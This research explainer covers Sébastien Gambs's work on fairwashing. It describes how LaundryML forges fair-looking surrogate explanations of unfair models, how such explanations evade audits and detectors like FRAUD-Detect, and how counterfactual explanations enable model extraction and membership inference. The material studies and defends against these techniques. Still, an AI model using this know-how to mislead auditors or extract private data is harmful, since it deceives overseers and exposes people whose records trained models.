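# Sébastien Gambs on fairwashing, privacy and the limits of explaining machine learning models

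## What is fairwashing, and how was it first demonstrated?

Sébastien Gambs is a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), where he has held the Canada Research Chair in Privacy-preserving and Ethical Analysis of Big Data since December 2017. According to his *Biography and research interests*, he finished his doctorate at the Université de Montréal in 2008, after research on quantum learning, and then worked in France until the end of 2015. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory, working on an identity card that protects its holder's privacy. From September 2009 he held a chair in the security of information systems, run jointly by the Université de Rennes 1 and the research institute Inria. He joined UQAM in January 2016. Much of his earlier work concerned location data and what it reveals about people.

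Fairwashing means promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects ethical values such as fairness. The definition comes from *Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji, Arai, Gambs and three colleagues. The paper focuses on one trick, in which a company with an unfair model gives an explanation of it that looks both accurate and fair. The word has since been used for other tricks too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) applies it to the manipulation of fairness audits in general, including tampering with the data sample an auditor uses to compute the statistics.

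### Explaining a model afterwards, or building a readable one

Models that score loan applicants or predict whether a prisoner will reoffend are often black boxes, meaning that outsiders can see their decisions but cannot follow their internal logic. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, this may be because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret.

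One response is to explain the black-box model after the fact, by training a second, simpler model to reproduce its answers on a set of cases. This surrogate model is one that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a rule list (an ordered series of if-then rules where the first rule that applies decides the case). A global explanation uses one surrogate model for all the decisions. A local explanation covers a single decision, so its surrogate model only has to imitate the black-box model on similar cases.

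The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate model gives the same answer as the black-box model. For a black-box model $b$, a surrogate model $c$ and a set of people $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Fidelity is not accuracy. A surrogate model can agree perfectly with a black-box model that is wrong about the world half the time.

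The other response is to make the decisions with a readable model in the first place. Explaining it then doesn't require a second model that imitates it, and people can read the rules that decided their case.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models and that explaining black boxes does harm. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the original model, so nobody would need the black box. Every surrogate model therefore differs from its black-box model somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

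Even a surrogate model that closely matches a black-box model's answers may compute them differently. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that refers to race, and completely misdescribe the computation. Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. They fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which it may not do beyond those correlations. If Rudin is right, a surrogate model made a black-box model look biased on weak grounds. Fairwashing also relies on a misleading surrogate model, but deliberately, to make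 an unfair model look fair.

Rudin says the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, is a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. It helped far more that the team could read the results, which let them find and fix errors in the data. A three-rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats the advice for setting insurance premiums.

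Newer evidence points somewhat the other way. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black-box model reached 0.917, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature reached 0.900, and a predictor built only from the black box's explanations reached 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown. It also acknowledges that fidelity scores don't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision. That limitation matters more for fairwashing than the 0.017 gap between the black box and the readable model, because the explanations tested came from standard methods that nobody had tuned to mislead.

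### How 90% agreement can hide a whole gap

Rudin treats the tenth of the explanations that are wrong as a reliability problem. The problem is worse if the surrogate model's maker can choose which explanations are wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a lender's black-box model accepts 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. The fairness gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, is 20 percentage points. The lender wants a surrogate model that has no gap and changes as few decisions as possible. A surrogate that accepts 30 people from each group meets both aims. It turns 10 acceptances in group A into rejections and 10 rejections in group B into acceptances. It still matches the black box on 180 of the 200 decisions, a fidelity of 90%.

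An outsider who knows only those two figures can't tell that the published rules are wrong in exactly the cases that made the lender unfair. The rules reject ten people in group A whom the lender accepted and accept ten in group B whom it turned down, and they make no other errors. The 90% figure doesn't reveal this pattern, so the rules look like a decent description of a fair lender.

Closing the gap can require changing an even smaller share of decisions when one group is smaller than the other. Changing one decision in a group of $n$ people moves that group's acceptance rate by $1/n$, so each change has a larger effect in the smaller group. If the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of all applicants and the gap is $g$, closing the gap requires changing a share $g \cdot p$ of all decisions. For two equal groups, that is $0.20 \times 0.5$, the 10% above. If group B is instead 100 people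 out of 1,000, with the same acceptance rates as before, the surrogate model only has to accept 20 more of them. This changes 20 decisions in 1,000, so fidelity is 98%.

These figures are a best case for the cheater, because they assume a surrogate model that can reverse any individual decision. A short list of readable rules cannot do that. Aïvodji and colleagues set out to test whether readable surrogate models come close enough in practice.

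### LaundryML

Aïvodji and colleagues describe a company that fears an audit of the model it uses to personalise its services. (An audit is a check by someone other than the model's owner, who often sees only the model's answers.) The company looks for a surrogate model that is fairer than its black-box model and shows it to the auditor, who may be an outside body or the users themselves. They call this rationalization, and they call the people for whom the model's decisions need explaining the suing group. They also point to a loophole in European law, which calls for explanations but doesn't define what counts as a valid one.

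The program they wrote, LaundryML, is a modified version of CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped create and that produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS. CORELS takes data in which every feature is a yes-or-no condition and searches for the rule list that best balances few errors with few rules. It can search a very large space because it discards whole families of lists as soon as it can show that none of them will beat the best list found so far.

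LaundryML changes two things. It first replaces the true outcomes in the data with the black-box model's answers for the suing group, so that an "error" now means a disagreement with the black box. Then it minimises a new objective:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{misclassification} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda\cdot K$$

Misclassification is the share of people on whom the rule list and the black-box model disagree, which is 1 minus fidelity. Unfairness is the rule list's own fairness gap. $K$ is the number of rules. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much fidelity the search trades for a smaller gap. At 0, the search ignores the gap and produces an honest imitation of the black-box model. The weight $\lambda$ penalizes each rule to keep the list short. With $\lambda = 0.005$, one of the values in the experiments, an extra rule must lower the rest of the objective by at least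 0.005 to be included.

The invented lender shows how $\beta$ works if we ignore the length of the list. A perfect copy of the black-box model has no disagreements and a gap of 0.20, so it scores $0.20\beta$. The levelled surrogate model has 10% disagreement and no gap, so it scores $0.10(1-\beta)$. The two scores are equal at $\beta = 1/3$. The program selects the honest copy below that value and the fairwashed surrogate above it. It will therefore select a deceptive model if enough weight is put on the gap, even though in another setting everyone would want the gap to be small.

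After LaundryML finds the best list, it forbids one of the conditions in that list and searches again. It does the same for the other conditions, then repeats the process with the best of the new lists until it has a set of candidates, 50 per run in the experiments. It produces several candidates partly because a single model is rarely the best on both fidelity and fairness, so somebody has to pick a compromise. The company may also care about things the formula leaves out, and can choose the most convenient candidate.

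Someone who wants to fairwash a model can usually choose from many surrogate models. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) attributes this to predictive multiplicity, which means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Surrogate models with similar fidelity can therefore differ considerably in fairness.

### What the experiments found

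Aïvodji and colleagues used two public datasets well known to fairness researchers for their biases. Adult Income holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The ProPublica recidivism data cover 6,167 people with criminal records in Florida in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The sensitive attribute is sex in the first dataset and race in the second.

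The researchers split each dataset into three parts. They trained the black-box model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the first part. They used the second as the suing group and tested the model on the third. The forests learned their gaps from the data, and the researchers planted no bias in them.

For the global explanations, they ran LaundryML with two values of $\lambda$ and six of $\beta$, giving 12 runs and up to 600 candidate lists per dataset. They kept the lists whose gap was at most half the black-box model's, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

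| | Adult Income | ProPublica recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the black-box model on the suing group | 84.31% | 65.86% |
| Fairness gap of the black-box model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Fairness gap of the chosen surrogate model | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen surrogate model | 0.908 | 0.748 |
| Importance rank of the sensitive attribute, black-box model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank of the sensitive attribute, surrogate model | last | 13th |

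The Adult result is the convincing one. The rule list agrees with the forest on about 91% of the suing group but shows less than half the forest's gap. The researchers selected for a smaller gap, so the finding is how closely the rule list still matched the forest.

ProPublica is a different story. A fidelity of 0.748 is weak agreement: the explanation is wrong about one person in four, and a coin toss would match any yes-or-no model about half the time. An auditor who asked for the figure would have good reason to send the explanation back. Nor does the smaller gap account for most of the loss. By the arithmetic of the lender example, cutting a gap from 0.17 to 0.080 requires changing at most 4.5% of decisions, whatever the sizes of the groups, and this surrogate model disagrees with the forest on 25%. Most of the disagreement probably comes from asking a handful of rules to imitate a forest.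 (On Adult the same sum gives at most 3.6%, against an actual 9.2%.)

The last two rows of the table come from FairML, an auditing tool that queries a model and ranks features by their influence on its output. Being male was the second most important feature in the random forest trained on the Adult dataset, but the least important in the surrogate model. For the ProPublica data, being white ranked 5th in the original model and 13th in the surrogate. An auditor who ran FairML only on the surrogate model would find little to object to.

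The rule lists, which *Fairwashing* prints beside the rankings, look harmless. The ProPublica list has four rules and a default. Two rules predict reoffending for people with long records, each covering a different range of prior offences. Among the rest, the list predicts no reoffending for anyone over 45, then reoffending for those with a juvenile offence in the category "other", and no reoffending for everybody else. It doesn't use race. The Adult list uses capital gains, being single, schooling and occupation, but not sex. A reader would probably find either list sensible, which is what the company in the scenario needs.

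The researchers then turned to single decisions, where the company owes an explanation only to the person who complains. They selected rejected women from the Adult suing group and rejected Black people from the ProPublica one, keeping everyone for whom the black-box model's gap among similar people exceeded 0.05. Similar people were the nearest tenth of the suing group. This left 2,634 people from Adult and 285 from ProPublica. For each person, LaundryML listed 50 candidate explanations, and the researchers looked for the least unfair one that gave the same answer as the black-box model.

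They nearly always found one. On Adult, an agreeing surrogate model existed for 92.90% of the women with $\beta$ at 0.1, 97.72% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.9. At 0.9, every woman's rejection had an explanation with a gap of exactly zero. On ProPublica, an agreeing model existed for everyone at every setting, and each person's explanation had at most half the black-box model's gap.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test is easy to pass. Fidelity for a single decision is 1 if the surrogate model agrees about that one person and 0 if it does not, whatever it predicts for the neighbours. A list with no rules that rejects everyone in the neighbourhood agrees with the rejection and has a gap of zero. A heavy weight on fairness pushes the search towards such uniform lists, which may partly explain why the share rises with $\beta$. The test's weakness also affects the person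 complaining, who sees only one decision and has no others to check the rule against.

In further runs on the Adult data, Aïvodji and colleagues replaced the random forest with three other kinds of black-box model, including a neural network, and separately tried other measures of fairness. LaundryML found usable candidates each time. The fairness gap used in the main results counts any difference in the rate of favourable decisions, whether it comes from the data or from the way the model learned. A gap of 0.13 therefore does not by itself prove that a model treats women worse than comparable men. But an explanation that understates the gap is misleading about the model, whether or not the gap was unjust.

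In LaundryML, the company leaves the black-box model unchanged and forges the explanation. Other researchers have shown the reverse. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recounts that a model can discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools for local explanations, show no sign of it. Those tools probe a model with artificially altered cases, which often look unlike any real person, and a model can treat such cases differently. An auditor can therefore be misled even when free to choose the explanation tool.

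These results show that fairwashing is possible, but the paper doesn't document any company doing it. The company that fears an audit is hypothetical, the authors trained the black-box models themselves, and they present the method mainly as a "proof-of-concept" to raise awareness. They also fitted each global explanation to the same people it was meant to satisfy. In the follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Arai, Gambs and Hara examined whether such an explanation would hold up for other people and whether an auditor could detect it.

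## Can an auditor detect a fairwashed explanation?

A company fits its fairwashed surrogate model to the people who complain, so the model might do worse on anyone else. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues reported that in preliminary runs, the fidelity of their surrogate models tended to be slightly lower on the test set than on the suing group. They thought that such an explanation might fail if more people joined the suing group, and that this could be a starting point for detecting it.

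If they were right, an auditor could keep a second group of people secret, apply the published rules to them and look for a drop in fidelity. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai, Gambs and Hara tested the idea on a larger scale and found that the drop is usually too small to be useful.

### New people and new models

The 2021 experiments cover four datasets. Adult Income and COMPAS (the ProPublica recidivism data) were also used in 2019. Bank Marketing describes 41,175 customers a Portuguese bank phoned to sell a term deposit, and Default Credit describes 29,986 credit card users in Taiwan. On each dataset the researchers trained four kinds of black-box model: neural networks, random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The last three combine many smaller models. The surrogate models were rule lists, decision trees or logistic regressions, which score a person using a weighted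 sum of their features.

They also used four measures of fairness, including the fairness gap. Of the other three, one compares the groups' rates of positive predictions only among people whose true outcome was negative, another compares them only among people whose true outcome was positive, and the third makes both comparisons.

LaundryML had used a weight to balance fidelity against fairness. This time the researchers capped the surrogate model's unfairness and searched for the highest fidelity within that cap. They repeated this for 300 caps and ten random splits of the data to show how much fidelity a cheater must give up for each reduction in unfairness.

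Fairwashing lowers an explanation's fidelity only slightly. Logistic regressions with less than half the black-box model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on Bank Marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Default Credit. This held for every measure of fairness. Logistic regressions trained with no cap on unfairness had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor who asks for the fidelity would see nearly the same number from an honest company and a dishonest one.

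Some of the four results are stronger evidence than others. On Default Credit, the black-box models had fairness gaps of only 0.02 or 0.03, so there was little unfairness to hide. On COMPAS, the gaps were large, between 0.24 and 0.28, but with a fidelity of 81%, the explanation disagreed with the black-box model for almost one person in five. Adult Income is again the strongest case, with gaps of 0.16 or 0.17 and a fidelity above 92%.

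The researchers then applied the surrogate models to people outside the suing group. The trade-off between fidelity and unfairness looked much the same. An auditor who tested explanations on a secret second group would catch only the few whose fidelity fell considerably. This isn't very surprising, because fairwashing is ordinary training under a fairness constraint, and a model that learns a real pattern from one random sample usually does about as well on another.

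But both groups in the experiment were random samples from the same dataset. The experiment doesn't cover the case where people who choose to sue a company differ from whatever second group an auditor can assemble. Such a difference wouldn't necessarily help the auditor, since an honest surrogate model may also do worse on a different population.

Companies often replace their models, and an explanation forged for the old model might contradict the new one, giving an auditor another way to detect fairwashing. To simulate an update, the researchers fitted a fairwashed explanation to one black-box model and measured its fidelity to the other three. In one case on Adult Income, a logistic regression had 95% fidelity to the neural network it was meant to explain, 94% to AdaBoost, 95% to the random forest and 93% to XGBoost. Some other explanations failed to transfer within the cap on unfairness.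 The successful transfers probably owe a lot to the similarity of the black-box models, which all learned from the same data and were about equally accurate.

### The Rashomon set

All this is possible because a fidelity figure doesn't single out one surrogate model. Researchers call the collection of models that perform almost equally well on a task the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Formally, for a reference model $f^*$ with loss $L(f^*)$ and a tolerance $\tau$, it is

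$$\{f : L(f) \le (1+\tau)\,L(f^*)\}.$$

Here the loss measures disagreement with the black-box model, so the members are all the surrogate models with nearly the best available fidelity.

The invented lender, which accepts 40% of group A and 20% of group B, shows how much the members' fairness gaps can differ. A surrogate model with 98% fidelity gets four of the 200 decisions wrong, and each error can move the gap by one percentage point in either direction. Its gap can therefore be anything from 0.16 to 0.24. At 90% fidelity there are 20 errors, and the range runs from 0 to 0.40. (Real surrogate models have less freedom, because they can't choose each error separately.)

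Aïvodji and his co-authors proposed this range as a measure of risk. They computed the fairness gaps that logistic regressions can reach at fidelities from 70% to 98%, and found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS. That fits their other results, in which Adult Income was easier to fairwash. An auditor can learn from the range how much a company could have hidden, but not whether it hid anything.

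To do that, the auditor needs something other than total fidelity. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sets a test for any candidate measure. It repeats the known attack on LIME and SHAP, in which manipulated explanations name harmless features. A good measure must score these below explanations that name the feature the model uses. For surrogate models, the 2021 paper had suggested checking whether fidelity is low in particular subgroups.

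### Where the errors fall

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, including Aïvodji and Gambs, turned that suggestion into a detector in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). Their theory starts from two rates. The true-positive rate $T$ is the share of people the black-box model accepts whom the surrogate model also accepts. The false-positive rate $F$ is the share of people the black-box model rejects whom the surrogate model accepts.

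Suppose that both rates are the same in the two groups. Such a surrogate model seems even-handed, but it understates the gap. When it misses some of the acceptances, the group with more acceptances loses more. When it wrongly accepts some of the rejected, the group with more rejections gains more. Both kinds of error pull the groups' acceptance rates together, and the result is

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} = (T - F)\cdot \text{gap}_{\text{black box}}.$$

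For the lender, with $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, the surrogate model accepts 41% of group A and 23% of group B. Its gap is 0.18 instead of 0.20, though nobody has manipulated anything.

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that if a black-box model has a gap, "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible". *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* repeats the conclusion. "Fairwashing" has a broader meaning here than it did in 2019, because it includes any understatement of the gap, intended or not.

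Even so, the claim is too strong. The proof shows that some understatement must remain when the error rates are equal across groups, but a surrogate model's error rates don't have to be equal. In a counterexample that is not in the paper, the false-positive rate stays at 0.05 in both groups and the true-positive rate stays at 0.95 in group B but rises to 1.00 in group A. The surrogate model then accepts 43% of group A and 23% of group B, so the gap is exactly 0.20 even though the model still makes mistakes. The paper's general equation also gives an understatement of zero. The theorem therefore holds for imperfect surrogate models with equal error rates, and an honest explanation of an unfair model can in principle show the whole gap.

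The detector, FRAUD-Detect, relies on the fact that deliberate fairwashing makes the error rates unequal. For each group it lists four rates: $T$, $F$ and their complements $1-F$ and $1-T$. It then measures how far apart the two lists are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{4} C_{A,j}\,\ln\frac{C_{A,j}}{C_{B,j}}$$

where $C_{A,j}$ and $C_{B,j}$ are the $j$-th rates on the lists for groups A and B. The score is zero if the lists match. If it exceeds a limit that the auditor has set, the detector flags the explanation. The auditor needs the suing group's data, the decisions those people received and the ability to query the surrogate model, but no access to the black-box model.

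The table applies the formula to three surrogate models for the lender. These are also worked examples, not results from the paper. The last is the levelled surrogate model that accepts 30 people from each group.

| Surrogate model | $T$ in group A / B | $F$ in group A / B | Fidelity | Gap shown | Score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 95% | 0.18 | 0 |
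| Gap reproduced exactly | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 96% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Levelled | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.125 | 90% | 0 | infinite |

The levelled model is easy to detect from its score because it loses acceptances only in group A and adds them only in group B. The score is infinite because the model never rejects anyone in group B whom the lender accepted, so the formula divides by zero. Surrogate models whose errors are less one-sided get finite scores. In the first two rows, the score is misleading, since the surrogate model that understates the gap scores perfectly and the one that reports it correctly scores slightly worse. The score measures how unevenly the errors fall, which is a clue to manipulation but not a measure of it.

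### What the detector catches

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing. They used the same four kinds of black-box model as in 2021, with logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogate models. The score generally rose as the fairwashing got stronger. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the fairness gap quadrupled the score.

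They also considered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay under its limit. The outcome depends heavily on the limit. On COMPAS, with an AdaBoost model whose gap is 0.214, a limit of 0.2 lets through a high-fidelity surrogate model with no gap. With a limit of 0.1, the fairest surrogate model that passes has a gap of 0.107.

The researchers regard this as evidence that the detector is robust. It's an improvement, but the company still succeeds under the stricter limit by the standard used in the 2019 experiments. There, an explanation counted as successfully fairwashed if it showed at most half of the gap, and 0.107 is half of 0.214.

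Lowering the limit further leads to false accusations. For the same pairing of COMPAS and AdaBoost, logistic regressions with slight fairwashing (5% on the researchers' scale) had an average score of 0.101, so even a limit of 0.1 would flag many of them. On Bank Marketing, the average scores stayed below 0.06 at 50% fairwashing, and the same limit would miss most of the fairwashed models. An auditor would have to set a new limit for each dataset, and would need examples of surrogate models that had not been fairwashed to do it well.

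Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. If a company knows everything the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. FRAUD-Detect compares the explanation with the company's own decisions, which the company knows.

An auditor who holds the suing group's data and decisions may not need the explanation to judge whether the black-box model is fair. The auditor can count how many people in each group the company accepted, which directly gives the model's gap for those people. The detector adds evidence about whether the explanation is honest, but the decisions are better evidence of the model's fairness, provided that they are the real ones and the people are representative.

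### Proving that the training was fair

One alternative is to have the company prove that its training process produced a fair model. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), another paper Gambs co-wrote, presents a way to do this for decision trees. It combines a training algorithm that builds fair trees with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company proves that its tree is a valid and fair result of training on its data without showing the auditor the tree or the data.

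According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the proof takes less than two minutes for a trained tree. The method also extends to ensembles of trees. It uses no surrogate model, so the company has no explanation to forge.

But the certificate is only as reliable as the data behind it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine certification schemes of this general kind and found six, including *Confidential-PROFITT*, at least partly vulnerable to companies that supply dishonest training data. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both papers. In their most striking demonstration, which concerned accuracy, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

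In these cases, the cryptography correctly proves a true statement about a particular dataset, but the auditor wants to know how the model treats people outside it. Luck and colleagues therefore call for audit data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which means collecting fresh data for each audit. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* presents a related approach, a protocol called OATH that certifies fairness on the data a provider receives while the model is in use.

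### When the company controls the evidence

Most audits will have no cryptographic proof, so the auditor will have to rely on data or answers from the company. If the company picks the data, it can choose a sample that makes its model look fairer. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* measures how much fairer the model can look before statistical tests reveal that the sample is unrepresentative. It scores fairness by the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates, where 1 means equality and regulators often require at least 0.8.

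On Adult Income, the true ratio was 0.30. The best sample that seven tests failed to detect reached 0.54 if the company handed over a tenth of its data and 0.42 if it handed over a fifth, both too low to pass the 0.8 rule. On a US income dataset with a true ratio of 0.67, however, the undetected ratio reached 0.95 with a tenth of the data and 0.84 with a fifth, so a model that looks unlawful could pass. Larger samples make cheating harder, so the paper recommends requiring them, as well as combining several tests and not letting the company choose the sample.

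An auditor who chooses the questions has a different problem, because the company may give the auditor different answers than it gives its customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who has privately collected cases with known correct answers. If the company gets too many of those cases wrong, the auditor treats its answers as manipulated. In tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide 10 to 20 percentage points of unfairness.

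Asking more questions helped the auditor only on some tasks. When the task was to recognise whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the amount a company could hide fell towards zero as the number of questions grew. On the other tasks, a company could still hide something however many questions the auditor asked. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest company can hide its changes among them.

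A second source of answers is more effective. In the 2026 revision of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, first posted in 2023, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the company's official audit interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. They propose comparing the interface's answers with a source the company hasn't tailored to the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see.

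The two sources needn't match perfectly. In a simulation on the Adult Income dataset, the auditor had to guess each person's gender from a first name and was right 94.2% of the time. When a company had altered just enough answers to look compliant, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries caught it 70% of the time. Cross-checking about 340 caught it every time but made the estimate of fairness less precise. The method fails if the company can influence the auditor's estimate of how reliable the guesses are, or can recognise the auditor on the public website.

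This approach also has some basis in real audits. The paper points to discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Researchers could find these discrepancies because they had access to both interfaces, though a discrepancy alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses similar problems in language models. Several auditors question a model and pool their statistics, since one auditor may struggle to ask enough questions. Some participants may secretly work for the provider and send invented numbers that make the model look fair. The proposed system, AUDITOPUS, gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones.

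*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the reasons models give for their decisions. Across five language models and four high-stakes domains, the justifications differed systematically between demographic groups in length, tone and expressions of uncertainty. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on these differences, which could occur even if the decisions themselves were fair. Neither study tries to fit a fairer-looking explanation to an unfair language model, which would be the closest equivalent of the 2019 experiment.

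## What can explanations and readable models reveal about personal data?

Most ways of detecting a fairwashed explanation require a company to disclose more information, whether decisions, samples of its data or a readable model. Those disclosures can expose private information about the people whose records trained the model. Gambs studied the same kind of exposure in his earlier work on location data.

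Deleting the names from records of people's movements doesn't make the records anonymous, because the movements themselves identify people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with each location known only to the nearest antenna and the nearest hour. Four recorded places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people. Gambs, Killijian and Núñez del Prado Cortez used this weakness in an attack described in *De-anonymization attack on geolocated data* (2014). They reduced each person's trace to a set of frequently visited places and the probabilities of moving between them. An attacker who has such a profile for a known person can look for the closest match in a dataset without names.

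A machine learning model is built from personal records. Although the model doesn't publish them, an explanation of its decision gives outsiders more information for inferring those records than the decision alone.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the decision about them, as in "you would have been accepted if you earned $42,000". For a person $x_0$ and a desired answer $y$, the usual method looks for the altered record $c$ that minimises

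$$L(b(c), y) + |c - x_0|,$$

where $b$ is the black-box model. The first term penalises a record that doesn't get the desired answer, and the second penalises distance from the real person.

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) gives an example from the Adult Income data in which a model predicted that a 33-year-old woman earned $50,000 or less. One counterfactual kept most of her record but gave her a doctorate, capital gains of $33,703 and a working week of 39 hours instead of 40. This is nearly useless as advice, but it is valuable to someone who wants to copy the model because it lies just across the boundary between the model's two predictions.

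Suppose a lender accepts everyone who earns at least $42,000. An outsider who asks about an applicant on $30,000 and hears "no" learns only that the threshold is higher than $30,000. If the refusal comes with the counterfactual above, one question reveals the whole rule. Real models have boundaries in many dimensions, so copying them takes more questions.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs tested this on neural networks trained on three datasets. Their attacker submitted records, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a new network on both. The table gives the fidelity of the copies, with ranges where it varied between settings.

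| | Adult Income | COMPAS | Default Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries with counterfactuals | 89% | 87–89% | 97% |
| 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | 94–95% | 92–94% | 98–99% |
| Decisions only | 81% (8,059 queries) | 71–85% (1,192 queries) | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The bottom row makes the attack look better than it is. On Adult Income, the copy trained on decisions alone predicted real incomes correctly 76.06% of the time, and about 76% of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. On Default Credit, the corresponding figures are 77.86% and about 78%. Both copies had probably learned to give nearly everyone the more common answer. Counterfactuals prevent this because each has the opposite decision from its original record, so the attacker has equal numbers of both. But an attacker without counterfactuals could also rebalance the data or train the copy better. On Adult Income,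 a constant answer would apparently achieve 81% fidelity, so the safer conclusion is that 1,000 counterfactuals raised fidelity from that level to about 94%.

The attacker didn't need to know the structure of the target network. An attacker who knew only how each feature was distributed, and not how the features were correlated, still reached a fidelity of about 93% on Adult Income. One who knew nothing about the population and generated random records reached only 84–86%.

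Fidelity rose further when the company returned several different counterfactuals per query, but that variety also makes the explanations useful to customers. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between realistic explanations and protection from attack. They doubt that the obvious defences would work well. A hidden watermark helps only if the thief offers the copy publicly, and a company watching for suspicious queries will struggle to notice a few hundred ordinary-looking ones spread over several accounts.

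Other researchers later developed stronger attacks. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, according to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Their attack needs counterfactuals that no small adjustment could bring closer to the original record.

Someone who copies a model steals a company's secret rather than personal data, but can then use the copy to prepare attacks on the people whose data trained the model. Counterfactuals can also leak personal data directly. A model's predictions tend to be more confident for people in its training data, who therefore tend to lie further from the decision boundary. In work that Oksuz and colleagues review, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance between a person and their counterfactual to guess whether that person was in the training data. On one credit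 dataset, they identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly naming 1% of those who were not. In several other settings, the attack did little better than guessing.

### Working back from a tree to its training data

A readable model needs no separate explanation, but it can also leak information about its training data. Decision trees and rule lists often include the number of training examples that ended up at each branch or rule. In *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, including Gambs, measured how far those counts narrow down the possible training data. The paper extends a method for decision trees that Gambs published with Gmati and Hurfin in 2012.

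The measure compares what an attacker doesn't know after seeing the model with what the attacker didn't know before. Let $N$ be the number of possible combinations of attributes for one person, and $N_i$ the number that the model still allows for the $i$-th of $n$ training examples. If all the remaining combinations are equally likely,

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 N_i}{n\,\log_2 N}.$$

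The logarithms are in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions the attacker would still have to ask. A result of 1 means the attacker learns nothing from the model, and 0 means the attacker can rebuild the whole dataset.

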